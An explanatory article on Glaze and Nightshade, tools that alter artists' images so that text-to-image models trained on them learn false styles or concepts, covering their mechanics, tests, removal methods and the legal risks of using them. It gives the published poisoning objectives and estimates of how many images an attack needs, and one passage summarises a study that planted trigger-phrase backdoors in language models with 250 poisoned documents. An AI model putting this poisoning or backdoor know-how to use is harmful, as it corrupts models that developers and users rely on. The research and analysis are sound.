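# Glaze and Nightshade: is poisoning AI training data legitimate protest or sabotage?

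## What Glaze and Nightshade do to an image and to a model

Glaze and Nightshade are free programs that make small changes to a digital picture, hard for people to see, so that an AI model trained on the picture learns something false from it. Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng's computer security laboratory at the University of Chicago released Glaze in March 2023 and Nightshade in January 2024, for artists who object to AI companies training on their work without permission. Zhao has compared Nightshade to putting hot sauce in your lunch so that nobody steals it from the office fridge, as The Week reported in *Nightshade*. DailyAI noted that critics liken Nightshade to a cyberattack, and 80 Level published an article titled *OpenAI Describes Artists' Use of Glaze & Nightshade as Abuse*.

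Security researchers use the term data poisoning for placing altered or misleading examples where they may enter training data, so that the trained model behaves wrongly. Whether a given use is fair protest or sabotage (deliberately impairing a system to obstruct or pressure its owner) depends a good deal on what the software changes and in whose model.

### How the models learn, and what artists objected to

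A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, the prompt. Developers train it on pairs of images and captions. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023), the research paper behind the first tool, describes the usual design. A feature extractor reduces each image to a set of numbers, called features, that record such things as objects, colours and style. A generator predicts these features from the caption, and training adjusts it until its predictions come close to the extracted features. When a user later types a prompt, the generator turns it into features and a decoder turns those into a picture. The model learns only from the pairing of words with features, so an image with misleading features teaches it a misleading association.

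The image-caption pairs come from scraping, the automated copying of images and text from websites. LAION-5B, a public dataset that Stability AI used to train Stable Diffusion, covers about five billion images from three billion web pages. Its compilers dropped pairs whose captions were very short or poorly matched the image, but did not screen out copyrighted work.

A base model is a general model that a developer trains on data of this size and offers to all users. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of training the first Stable Diffusion from scratch at 150,000 hours of processor time, or about $600,000, and notes that developers therefore tend to keep training an existing model on newly collected pictures. This means a picture posted today can be used to train a model that already exists.

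Fine-tuning, which means further training a finished model on a small set of images, takes much less data and computing power than training a model from scratch. By late 2022 hobbyists were using it for style mimicry, the production of new images in a particular artist's style. They needed as few as 20 pictures and less than 20 minutes on a low-end graphics card. A Reddit user did this with the work of the American artist Hollie Mengert and gave the resulting model away. Mimicking the Polish painter Greg Rutkowski didn't require fine-tuning, because the base models had already trained on many of his pictures with his name attached, and typing his name into a prompt produced his style. In November 2022 artists flooded ArtStation, a large portfolio site, with anti-AI images for several weeks, until the site banned the images.

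The Glaze researchers surveyed 1,207 people, nearly all of them full-time or freelance artists. Of the artists, 97% expected AI mimicry to reduce job security for some of their colleagues, and 88% expected it to discourage students from studying art. Among those who posted work online, 53% had already cut back or taken work down, or planned to. Most participants objected to the scraping of existing work without permission or payment, not only to the existence of AI pictures. One wrote that they would have no problem with a system that asked artists and paid them. The survey went out through artists' professional groups, including one that was raising money to fight AI companies, so the percentages probably represent alarmed and organised artists better than the profession as a whole.

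Artists could formally object by opting out, using a notice, a list entry or a line in a website's robots.txt file (a text file of instructions for automated visitors) to ask others not to scrape a work or train on it. In the Nightshade paper, Shan and colleagues call such measures "not enforceable or verifiable". They are hard to enforce because compliance is voluntary. Larger companies have promised to respect robots.txt, but smaller ones have little reason to. Even the companies that offered opt-outs in 2023 made them cumbersome for artists to use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nightshade Data Poisoning Tool Could Help Artists Fight AI*.

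Verifying that a company has honoured an opt-out is harder still. Artists can look through a public dataset, and many have found their own pictures in LAION-5B, according to the University of Chicago page on Glaze. With a private dataset, an outsider can examine only the model's output. *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* (Wright, 2026) reports on a study in which two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared AI-generated images with counterfactual versions to see whether they could attribute an image to particular training pictures. For diffusion models, the kind behind Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, they found it impossible to draw a direct causal link from one work to one output. This doesn't settle whether a company honoured an opt-out, since a work can be in the training data without leaving a traceable mark on any single image, but it means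 that an artist who suspects a breach cannot prove it from the model's output.

The remaining option was to stop showing work in public or put it behind a log-in page. People who find clients by posting samples could lose business that way.

### The laboratory and the artists

The project began with an email in 2022, according to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025). Kim Van Deun, a Belgian fantasy illustrator, asked whether Fawkes, an earlier program from the same laboratory that alters photographs of faces to defeat facial recognition, would protect paintings. It would not, but she told the researchers about an upcoming online town hall held by the Concept Art Association, a body for artists who design characters and settings for films and games. Zhao attended and suggested several ideas. One was software that would turn scraped art into digital junk. Another, more conciliatory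 idea was a way to track how much of an artist's work had gone into a model, so that the artist could receive a share of the profit. Karla Ortiz, the concept artist who hosted the meeting, said she would love a tool that made a model produce bananas whenever someone typed her name. She later became lead plaintiff in a class action against several image-generator companies.

Work on Glaze started in December 2022 and took three months, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine*. Ortiz and other artists supplied pictures for testing, advised on how much visible change they would accept, and shared the surveys with their colleagues. The paper appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium, a leading computer security conference, in August 2023 and won a distinguished paper award. The Nightshade paper followed that October, and University of Chicago's *Download Nightshade*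 (2024) dates the first public version to 18 January.

Both tools spread quickly. Glaze passed a million downloads by July 2023, according to conference slides by Shawn Shan (2023), the doctoral student who wrote its algorithm. Nightshade was downloaded 250,000 times in its first five days. By March 2025, Chicago magazine reported more than five million downloads for Glaze and more than two million for Nightshade. In June 2025, the University of Cambridge reported almost nine million for the two together when it announced a method for removing both protections. An undated University of Chicago Magazine article reports almost seven million for Glaze alone. The laboratory is still working on the problem. Glaze has reached version 2.2, and IEEE's *Protecting Human Creators from Generative AI* announced a lecture by Zhao on the tools for September 2026.

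Downloads are a rough measure of use, because one artist may download several versions. Only the AI companies can find out how many altered pictures have reached a training set.

### Glaze: a false style

Earlier cloaking programs, such as Fawkes, shifted all of an image's features away from their true values at once. This failed on art because most of the permitted change went to features such as the shape and position of objects, which artists don't mind a mimic learning. Artists want to hide their style, which nobody has a formula for.

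Glaze gets round the missing formula by making a comparison picture. The program picks a target style some distance from the artist's own, then uses an existing style-transfer model to repaint the picture in it, with the same subject and layout but, say, Van Gogh's brushwork. The repainted version never goes online. It serves only to show where the features ought to move, and Glaze then searches for a slight alteration of the original whose features come as close as possible to the repainted picture's:

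minimise over δ:  Dist( Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T)) ),  subject to |δ| < p

Here x is the artist's picture and δ is the perturbation, the small change to its pixels. Φ is the feature extractor, Ω(x, T) is the picture repainted in target style T, and Dist is the distance between two sets of features. |δ| measures how noticeable the change is to a person, and p is its upper limit. Because x and Ω(x, T) share a subject and layout, they differ mainly in style, so most of the allowed change goes toward shifting the style features. A model fine-tuned on a set of these altered pictures draws the artist's subjects in the wrong style. A partial shift is often enough, because a clumsy blend of realism and thick Van Gogh strokes is of little use to someone who wants a convincing imitation.

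To test this, Shan and colleagues fine-tuned models on pictures by four living artists, who had lent unpublished work, and by 195 historical painters. They then showed artists some of the imitations beside originals and asked how well the protection had worked. For the living artists, with Stable Diffusion as the base model, 94.3% of raters called the protection successful when Glaze had altered the pictures, compared with 4.6% when the pictures were unaltered. A classifier also placed about 96% of the imitations from models trained on altered pictures outside the artist's own genre. When only a quarter of an artist's pictures were altered, the success rating was still 87.2%. More than 92% of artists were willing to post pictures altered at the strength used in these tests instead of the originals, and about a third would have accepted a change four times as large and plainly visible.

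The raters belonged to the community the tool is meant to protect, and they counted the tool as successful if an imitation was ugly, as well as if it was in the wrong style. Neither point is enough to account for a jump from 5% to 94%. The more serious limits are that pictures mimics downloaded before 2023 are unprotected and that later methods may defeat the tool. The makers have acknowledged the second limit from the start, and other researchers have since partly demonstrated it.

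Glaze is also narrow in scope. The project's page describes it as a defence against fine-tuning on an individual's style, with little or no effect where the base model has already learned the style, as with Van Gogh. This seems to conflict with the paper, where Glaze scored 93.3% for historical painters, probably because the test measured fine-tuning on altered Van Goghs, whereas in practice a person who wants an image in his style can generate one with the base model.

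### Nightshade: a false dog

Nightshade targets the base model's ability to draw a concept, meaning a word or phrase such as "dog" or "fantasy art". The crude way to make a model draw cats when a user asks for dogs is to post photographs of cats with captions that mention dogs. This works in the laboratory with 500 to 1,000 such pairs, but the mismatch is easy to detect, both for people and for the software that developers already use to discard bad captions.

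Nightshade removes the visible mismatch. It starts from a real photograph of a dog with a truthful caption. For comparison it uses an anchor image, a typical picture of a cat that an openly available text-to-image model has generated. It then alters the dog photograph so that its features resemble the cat's while the picture goes on looking like a dog. The published objective is

minimise over δ:  D( F(xₜ + δ), F(xₐ) ),  subject to ‖δ‖ < p

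- t is the caption, for instance "a photo of a dog", and xₜ is the clean photograph that matches it.
- δ is the perturbation, so xₜ + δ is the picture that goes online.
- xₐ is the anchor image, the cat.
- F is the feature extractor of a text-to-image model to which the person making the poison has access.
- D is the distance between two sets of features.
- ‖δ‖ is the size of the change as a human viewer would perceive it, and p is the limit on that size.

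A dog picture altered by Nightshade still looks like a dog to a person, and its caption is about a dog, but the features a model extracts from it are close to those of a cat. After training on enough of these pairs, the model generates a cat when prompted for a dog.

Apart from the symbols, this is the same formula as Glaze's, but the target is a picture of a different thing rather than the same thing in another style. Yet when Shan and colleagues tried using Glaze to poison base models, they needed about 800 images, hardly fewer than with false captions. Nightshade needed around 100 in their tests. The formula can't explain that difference, and they offer two other reasons for it.

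One reason Nightshade can work is "concept sparsity," the Nightshade paper's term for how little of even a huge training set any one concept occupies. In LAION-Aesthetic, a subset of LAION-5B with 600 million image-caption pairs, about 0.1% of captions mention dogs and 0.04% mention fantasy. More than 92% of concepts each appear in less than 0.04%. Someone who wants to corrupt "dog" therefore only has to outweigh the images of dogs and closely related concepts.

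At a rate of 0.1%, a dataset of 600 million images would still contain about 600,000 images of dogs. The paper's figure of thousands of examples per concept fits the small model that the group trained from scratch on a million pairs. The pretrained models in its tests had already learned each concept from an average of 986,000 related images. Continued training probably explains part of why the poison still worked on those models. The researchers mixed it into an update of 100,000 new pairs, which at the same 0.1% rate would contain only about a hundred ordinary dog images.

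The other reason is that the poisoned pairs are consistent. Ordinary pictures of dogs vary in breed, pose, background and quality, and their captions are often vague. Each picture and its caption nudge the model's weights in a slightly different direction, and many of the nudges cancel out. The poisoned pairs are designed to be uniform. Their captions concentrate on the one concept, and their anchor images all show the same substitute in the most typical form the generating model can produce. A hundred poisoned pairs can therefore outweigh a much larger number of ordinary ones. This also makes the tool a collective one, since pictures from different artists reinforce each other only if they push a concept the same way.

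### Whose model, and to what end

The two tools differ most in whom they affect. Glaze disrupts attempts to copy the artist who uses it. People who never fine-tune a model on that artist's pictures won't notice it, and the base model works as before. Nightshade, as Shan and colleagues describe it, is aimed at the base model, and so at the output every user gets. If it succeeds, a teacher who asks for a picture of a dog gets a cat, and the damage also reaches related words such as "puppy".

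The two tools also benefit artists differently. Glaze directly protects the artist who uses it. Nightshade leaves the artist's style open to mimicry, and the download page advises artists at risk of mimicry not to post pictures treated with Nightshade alone. Its benefit to them is indirect and depends on AI companies changing how they obtain pictures.

Nightshade's makers say they want "not to break models" but to make it more expensive to train on unlicensed pictures (*New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines*, 2024). Each scraped picture is meant to add a small cost, until paying artists for a licence becomes the sensible choice. Zhao told the University of Chicago podcast *Fighting Back Against AI Piracy* that the tool gives "a little bit of teeth to copyright". Shan told Keegan (2023), in *Meet Nightshade*, that companies take what they like because artists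 can do nothing about it, and that a risk of damage gives both sides a reason to work together. He added that artists also win if a company detects and discards the altered pictures, because the company is then not training on their work.

Anyone can use the method, not only artists, and it can also be used against scrapers that honor opt-outs. The paper itself mentions that a company could poison "luxury cars" so that models draw its own brand. When Keegan raised this, Shan conceded that some companies' actions might cause collateral damage, but thought it worth accepting to give artists a way to fight back.

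"Not to break models" is a fair description of the goal, but the method depends on being able to break them. An altered picture burdens a developer only if training on it does harm, or if finding and removing it takes work. University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide* recommends against labelling pictures as treated, because developers would then filter them out easily and the poison would almost certainly fail "its purpose". This advice is hard to square with Shan's remark that filtering counts as a win. If developers acted on a label, the picture would stay out of training, which is all that an opt-out is meant to achieve, but filtering it would take almost no work and so put no pressure on them to buy a licence.

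## How much damage the tools cause in tests and in practice

Nearly all the evidence that Nightshade can damage a model comes from experiments by the tool's makers, on training runs much smaller than those of a large developer.

### The Nightshade experiments

In 2023 Shan and colleagues tested the attack on four text-to-image models. They trained one from scratch on a million image-caption pairs. The other three (Stable Diffusion 2, its larger successor SDXL, and DeepFloyd) were already trained, and the researchers updated each with 100,000 new pairs from LAION, although an appendix to the paper gives the number as 50,000. They put the poisoned images into the training data themselves, so the tests show what such images do once they reach a model, but not how many would reach one.

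The experiments covered 121 concepts, both objects and art styles. The main measure was the attack success rate, the share of a poisoned model's images that fail to show the requested concept. An automatic classifier and 185 people recruited online scored the images. The success rate was 70–80% with 50 poisoned images of a concept and over 84% with 200.

Damage to one concept spread to others close to it in meaning. A model trained on poisoned images of dogs also had trouble with "puppy" and "wolf". *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes this to models using much of the same structure to represent related words. The spread makes the attack stronger, since a user can't get round a broken "dog" by asking for a puppy, but also less precise, since an artist who corrupts one word doesn't choose which related words are affected.

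Poisoning many concepts at once made the model worse at generating images in general. When the researchers poisoned 250 concepts in SDXL with 100 images each, its FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) rose from 15.0 to 39.6. FID compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones, and lower scores are better. The drop in quality is large, but it took 25,000 poisoned images. If the update was the usual 100,000 pairs, at least a fifth of the new training data was poison, far more than artists could expect to achieve in a commercial training set.

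### From a hundred images to several thousand

The best-known claim about Nightshade is that fewer than 100 poisoned images can corrupt a concept. Zhao has also said that damaging the largest models would take thousands. Both can be true, because the number needed depends on how many ordinary pictures of the concept the same round of training includes.

The word "dragon" appears in 0.049% of the captions in LAION-Aesthetic. At that rate, an update of 100,000 image-caption pairs contains about 49 ordinary dragon pairs, and 100 poisoned ones would outnumber them about two to one. The low figure therefore applies to a developer that updates a finished model in small batches without checking them.

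A model that trains from scratch sees all its dragons in one run. In the from-scratch tests, a successful attack needed poisoned images equal to about 2% of the clean images of the concept. The researchers checked this for concepts with between 5,000 and 100,000 clean images, so the poison needed ranged from roughly 100 images to 2,000. For a model trained on all 600 million pairs in LAION-Aesthetic, the same proportion gives:

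600,000,000 × 0.049% = 294,000 ordinary dragons

294,000 × 2% ≈ 5,900 poisoned dragons

This is a rough estimate, and probably a low one. It extrapolates the 2% rule to about three times the largest number of clean images in the tests. It also ignores clean images of related concepts, which help the model keep producing dragons correctly. Captions that mention dragons or something closely related make up 0.104% of the dataset, and 2% of those would be about 12,500 images. The number would be higher still for a training set of several billion pairs.

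Nightshade's users could plausibly produce several thousand poisoned images. The program has been downloaded more than two million times, by Chicago magazine's count, so one image for every 340 downloads would be enough. But those images would all have to target the same concept, such as dragons. Nightshade poisons a single concept per picture, and the University of Chicago user guide asks artists to choose one word for the main subject and put it in a caption, in the alt-text (the description attached to a web image) or somewhere nearby. If artists poison whatever they happen to have painted, they will spread their effort over many words, and most of those words will get too little poison to matter. The pictures must also go online before a developer collects its data. The tool does nothing to models that have already trained on an artist's work, as Michigan Public (2023) reported before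 the release.

### Cleaning pictures treated with Glaze

Glaze, by contrast, has to work against a person who has picked an artist to copy and can try several ways of undoing the protection. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran the most thorough outside test, reported in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*. They treated work by five historical and five contemporary artists with Glaze or one of two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, at the strongest settings, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 pictures per artist.

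Online workers compared each imitation made from an artist's treated pictures with one from a model trained on the untreated pictures. Some judged which image looked better and others which was closer to the artist's style. They would choose the imitation made from treated pictures about half the time if the protection did nothing, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

For Glaze, the figure was 30% even when the researchers didn't try to remove the protection. They calculated that the Glaze team's own results implied at most 10%, and traced the gap to small differences in the fine-tuning software and its settings, which artists can't control. They then tried four fairly simple ways of cleaning the pictures, mostly built from tools that existed before Glaze. The best of these raised the median to 40% or slightly more for every protection tool. When they kept the best of the four results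 for each image, the imitations were at least as good as those made from unprotected art for most artists, although this comparison favors the mimic, who gets four attempts against one.

The cleaning worked about equally well for contemporary artists (43.5%) and historical ones (42.2%). This matters because the makers of Glaze had dismissed an earlier cleaning method, IMPRESS, partly on the ground that it had little effect for artists whose styles the base model hadn't already learned.

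Ten artists is a small sample, and the results varied widely among them. The raters were online workers, not artists; most artists the researchers approached were reluctant to help with a study that would expose weaknesses in the tools. Artists might notice faults in an imitation that these raters missed, which could explain part of the difference from the Glaze evaluation, where artists did the rating. But many people who buy illustrations aren't artists either, so non-artists' judgement is relevant to whether a copy can take away work.

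Cleaning protected images has since become easier. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary image-to-image models, which redraw a picture according to a written instruction, against six protection schemes. They did not test Glaze or Nightshade, but they did test Mist, which interferes with the same part of an image model as Glaze does.

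One test in the study used 19 Van Gogh paintings treated with Mist. When a model was fine-tuned on them, a classifier ranked Van Gogh among its top three guesses for only 1.3% of the model's images. That figure rose to 74.6% when FLUX, an openly available model, redrew the paintings before fine-tuning, and to 48.2% with an older, purpose-built method. However, even with FLUX, Van Gogh was the classifier's first guess only 4.1% of the time, so the study's claim to have made Mist "ineffective" seems too strong for this test.

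In another test, people compared images based on pictures cleaned by OpenAI's GPT-4o with images based on pictures that never had any protection, and rated the former as better depictions more than 80% of the time. The pictures were of cats, and an image-to-image model can redraw a cat very well but lose the brushwork that a mimic wants, so the result is better evidence about subjects than about style. The study is only indirect evidence about Glaze. But it also found that newer and larger models generally removed the protections better, which is a bad sign for any tool of this kind, because a picture posted today will have to withstand future models too.

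### Filtering out Nightshade

A developer worried about Nightshade has an easier task than a mimic, because the developer only has to recognise a treated picture and leave it out, while the mimic has to clean it well enough to learn from it. LightShed, a method from Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), both detects treated pictures and cleans them. It learns what the changes look like from examples that anyone can make with the free tools. In tests, it detected 99.98% of images treated with Nightshade and didn't wrongly flag any clean ones. At that rate, only about one of the 5,900 poisoned dragon pictures would get through.

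This result is the strongest evidence against Nightshade being a threat to base models. Scanning billions of images costs money, which serves the makers' aim of making it more expensive to train on scraped pictures. But developers already filter these images in other ways, and adding one more filter is probably cheap compared with paying for licences.

A new version of Nightshade might escape a detector trained on the old one, but a minor change may not be enough, because Foerster and colleagues found that a single model could recognise pictures from several protection tools. LightShed's ability to remove the alterations these tools make is less certain than its ability to detect them. When Pleimling and colleagues tried LightShed on Mist, raters preferred images based on unprotected pictures in over 85% of comparisons. The LightShed team present their work as a warning to artists, and Ahmad-Reza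 Sadeghi, a team member, told the University of Cambridge that they see it as "a chance to co-evolve defenses".

Better captions are a weak defence. Developers used to rely on whatever text accompanied a picture on the web. Today's text-to-image models train on detailed captions written by vision-language models, AI models that describe pictures in words, according to Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*. This would stop the crude attack with false captions. But a captioning model will tend to label a picture treated with Nightshade correctly, and the poison depends on a correct label. When Shan and colleagues tested machine-written captions, Nightshade's success fell by less than 6%. Such captions may even help the attack where an artist has forgotten to add a description.

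Wu and colleagues, from the same Chicago laboratory, also tried to make the captioning model itself describe pictures wrongly, and succeeded more than 73% of the time against commercial services from Google and Microsoft. Some defences worked, but an attacker who knew about them could get round them. Wu and colleagues expect a "cat-and-mouse game" that lowers the quality of training data and makes models more expensive to develop. Their attack is separate from Nightshade, so its success rate doesn't apply to the pictures that artists have been treating with it since 2024.

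### The makers' reply

In a note on the work of Hönig and colleagues, Zhao's laboratory at the University of Chicago confirmed that the best cleaning method had a significant effect on the first version of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0. The team argued that the method also often ruins the picture, especially faces and heavily textured or high-contrast work, because it replaces much of the original with guesses, so a mimic who removes more of Glaze also loses more of the style. This argument weakened somewhat when the team received Hönig and colleagues' code and found that it produced better images than their own reconstruction had. The team now says the method's effect varies a lot between artists and is strongest for smooth, clearly coloured pictures and for styles that base models already know well, such as anime and cartoons.

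They also adjusted Glaze in version 2.1 to counter this method, and Hönig and colleagues accept that the update targets the attacks they studied. Version 2.2 adds support for newer graphics cards, according to the Glaze Project's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*. Neither change was a response to LightShed, which is not on the list of known attacks on the project's explanatory page.

The larger disagreement is about whether a protection that someone will eventually break is worth having. The makers compare Glaze to antivirus software, firewalls and spam filters, which are useful although none is perfect. On the University of Chicago page on Glaze, they call it "not a permanent solution" and say they hope it will help artists until law and regulation catch up. They offer it as a deterrent, since a mimic who must clean every picture, and may still get a poor copy, might choose an easier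 target or give up.

The comparison with a spam filter holds only in part. An updated filter only needs to catch new spam because old spam no longer matters, whereas a picture stays valuable to a mimic for years. The makers expect artists to treat their work again as new versions of the tools appear, but this doesn't protect copies that people have already downloaded.

Hönig and colleagues worry most about artists who post work they would otherwise have kept private because they trust the tool. For these artists, weak protection could be worse than none. Artists who have to post samples to find clients benefit from even partial protection, and the drawbacks are mainly the time it takes and some loss of image quality. Whether the tool helps therefore depends on how well users understand its limits. The project explains these limits openly on a page that also assures readers that adding noise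 to a picture doesn't break Glaze, but Hönig and colleagues found that adding noise alone weakened version 1.1.1 considerably.

### Evidence from models in use

As of December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed a case of Nightshade degrading a commercial model. No developer has reported one, and no outside researcher has traced a fault in a released model to treated pictures. Artists have downloaded the tool in large numbers, its makers have used it to damage their own copies of real models, and other researchers can detect pictures treated with it.

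The lack of a confirmed case is fairly good evidence against large effects, because users would notice within hours if a popular model started drawing cats for people who asked for dogs. Nightshade had been available for more than a year when OpenAI released an image model in March 2025 that could imitate Studio Ghibli's animation well enough to set off a wave of memes, as the University of Cambridge recounted. A developer can also test a model before release and restore an earlier copy if a concept has broken.

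Smaller effects would be much harder to see. A company might spend more on filtering, discard a bad training run or avoid portfolio sites altogether, and it would have little reason to tell anyone. The tools' makers say they want to impose these costs, but nobody outside the companies can currently say whether the costs amount to millions of dollars or nothing.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from institutions including Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested data poisoning on language models. They trained 72 models, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and mixed a few poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The aim was to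 create a backdoor, a hidden fault that appears only when a prompt contains the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The models wrote normally when the trigger was absent.

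This is strong evidence that a large training set doesn't by itself protect a model from poisoning. It seems to contradict the 2% rule, under which the amount of poison needed grows with the amount of clean data. The likely explanation is that ordinary text contains little or nothing that trains a model to respond differently to the trigger phrase, so adding more of it does little to weaken the poison's effect. To poison the word "dog," however, Nightshade has to outweigh hundreds of thousands of ordinary dog pictures.

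The attack by Souly and colleagues left the models' normal behaviour intact, while Nightshade is meant to spoil a model's response to a common word. Souly and colleagues also put their documents straight into the training data, so the documents didn't have to look normal to a reader or get past a filter like LightShed. They tested no image models, so the figure of 250 can't be applied to artists' pictures. The closest equivalent in an image model would be an attack on an invented word, or on the name of an artist so little known that hardly any other pictures are labelled with it.

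## Whether poisoning one's own images is lawful

As of December 2026, no court is known to have ruled on Glaze or Nightshade, and no one is known to have been prosecuted for using them. In April 2026, three Monash University researchers wrote in Stuff that the legal status of data poisoning by individuals was unclear and that American or British computer-misuse laws might impose criminal penalties. Other scholars have written about data poisoning in general, mostly before Nightshade existed, and judges have ruled on related disputes over scraping. Any answer for artists has to draw on those arguments and rulings, and on several points it is a guess about what a court would do.

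### A picture on the artist's own website

Suppose an American artist treats a painting of a dog with Nightshade and posts it on her own website, where she uses robots.txt to ask AI crawlers to stay away. A developer's crawler copies the picture anyway, and the developer trains a model on it.

The law most likely to apply is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal statute against hacking. To convict someone under 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(5)(A), a prosecutor must prove that they knowingly caused "the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally caused damage "without authorization" to a protected computer.

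The "protected computer" element is easy to prove. The definition covers any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, including computers abroad, so a developer's training servers qualify.

**Transmission.** The prosecutor would probably succeed here too. A picture is information, and the artist's web server sends it when the crawler requests it. Courts have read "transmission" broadly. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes one case in which a radio signal that jammed a police dispatch system counted as a transmission, and another in which the court held that the transmitted information need not be malicious. The artist could reply that the developer caused the transmission by sending a crawler. But that argument would hardly excuse someone who plants a virus on a web page and waits for visitors to fetch it.

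**Intentional damage.** Under the statute, damage means impairing the "integrity or availability" of data, software, computer systems or information. Making a model draw cats when users ask for dogs seems to fit, and *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) describes poisoning as "very likely" to count. The artist could argue that the developer's own training software, not her picture, changed the model. I doubt that a court would give this much weight, since Nightshade alters the picture so that training on it will have that effect.

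Proving causation is a bigger obstacle. A single treated picture has no measurable effect, and nobody has publicly confirmed that treated pictures have degraded a commercial model. The prosecutor would have to trace a fault in the model to this artist's picture of a dog, among millions of other pictures.

The CFAA also punishes attempts and conspiracies, so failure to do any damage is not a complete defence. The maximum sentence for a first offence is ten years in prison if the conduct caused, or would have caused, at least $5,000 of loss in a year or one of several other listed harms, and one year otherwise. Conspiracy matters because Nightshade works best when many people poison the same concept. Shan and colleagues suggest that content owners might coordinate on shared terms. This would make the poison more effective, but it would also give a prosecutor evidence of an agreement.

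An attempt charge would depend heavily on what the artist intended. Her robots.txt line would help her, because a crawler that obeyed it would never have collected the poisoned images. But the prosecutor could point to the software's purpose and to the user guide's advice against labelling treated images. An artist who had written online that she hoped to wreck a model would be in a much worse position than one who had said only that she wanted to be left alone.

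The case for liability is weakest on the requirement that the damage be "without authorization". The developer chose to copy the picture, against the artist's request, and to train on it. She sent the developer nothing unsolicited and used no part of its system. Read literally, though, the words favour the prosecutor, because no developer agrees to have its model damaged.

Calo and colleagues argue similarly that when people trick a device without breaking into it, any damage comes through a mechanism the owner has authorised. They cite *United States v. Kane*, in which a gambler found a sequence of buttons that made an electronic poker machine declare him the winner. The court refused to apply the CFAA because he had not circumvented any security, but the decision is unpublished and carries little weight as precedent.

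Calo and colleagues also compare a person who defaces a stop sign so that a driverless car misreads it with a person who wears make-up that defeats facial recognition. People may paint their own faces as they like, but they have no right to alter a stop sign. Calo and colleagues concede that the CFAA doesn't clearly separate the two cases. The artist is much closer to the person wearing make-up, since she has altered only her own picture. If the statute applied to her, it would be hard to explain why it didn't apply to people who post jokes or false statements that they expect crawlers to collect.

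A conviction on these facts therefore seems unlikely, mainly because of authorization and the difficulty of proving causation. But there is still enough risk that a careful lawyer wouldn't promise an artist she was safe.

### Why *Van Buren* doesn't settle it

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered whether a police officer had exceeded his "authorized access" under a different part of the CFAA, section 1030(a)(2), by searching a police database in order to sell information from it. The Court adopted a "gates-up-or-down" test. Computer crime scholar Orin Kerr explained in ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* that a violation requires somebody to bypass a gate that is down.

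An artist who posts poisoned images on her own website doesn't bypass any access restriction, so she is unlikely to be liable under section 1030(a)(2). *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (Kilovaty, 2024) argues that manipulating an AI system can amount to unauthorized access, but even that argument relies on a user getting around restrictions in the system's code.

But section 1030(a)(5)(A) concerns damage and doesn't mention access, so it can apply to an outsider who never enters the computer. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* (2023) summarises all seven categories of CFAA offence as involving unauthorized access, and a court that took the same view might read that requirement into the damage offence, even though the text doesn't contain it.

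*Tenth Circuit Broadens CFAA 'Loss' Beyond Technological Harm* quotes a passing comment by the Supreme Court that linked damage and loss to "the typical consequences of hacking". This helps the artist, who did not hack anything, but the Court's example was the corruption of files, which supports a developer whose model no longer works properly.

### Pictures sent straight to the developer

In a variation on this case, the developer invites the public to contribute captioned pictures under terms that forbid misleading captions, and the artist uploads photographs of cats labelled as dogs.

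She now starts the transmission herself and directs it at the developer's computer. The developer hasn't ignored an opt-out, and she has accepted a rule against what she is doing. Siva Kumar and colleagues analysed a case close to this one. They assumed a legitimate user bound by terms of service that prohibit interference, and concluded that poisoning would violate section 1030(a)(5)(A) on its face. Their example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours because users had taught it to make racist remarks.

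It is not settled whether breaking a website's terms makes the damage unauthorized. Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* points out that *Van Buren* left open whether contracts and policies, as well as technical barriers, can limit a person's access. Calo and colleagues imagine a start-up that asks internet users to supply and rate examples of risky behaviour for a credit-scoring model. Teenagers upload thousands of pictures of skateboarding, all rated as cautious, and one of the teenagers later gets a loan and defaults. Calo and colleagues found this case ambiguous because the teenagers were arguably just following the start-up's badly designed rules. That defence mostly fails if the rules expressly forbid mislabelled pictures.

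The developer could also sue for breach of contract, which would be simpler than a criminal case because it wouldn't require proof that the artist meant to cause damage. Siva Kumar and colleagues mention tortious interference as another possible claim. Neither claim fits the first scenario well, because an artist who posts on her own website has made no agreement with the developer about what appears there.

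The CFAA allows civil suits, usually where losses reach $5,000 in a year. Loss includes the cost of responding to an offence and assessing the damage, so a developer could count money spent inspecting a training set. The developer would also have to prove a violation.

Many artists post on portfolio sites and social networks, which fall between these two situations. If a site's terms let its owner train on uploaded work, an artist who accepts them and then uploads poisoned pictures has a weaker argument that the owner used the work without permission.

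### Britain and the European Union

Section 3 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to do something to a computer that you know is unauthorised, if you intend to impair the operation of a computer or program or the reliability of data, or are reckless about doing so. The maximum sentence is ten years. The offence is broader than the American one because it covers the "reliability of data", which describes poisoning rather well, and because it includes recklessness. An artist who didn't want to damage a model but knowingly took the risk could still be guilty.

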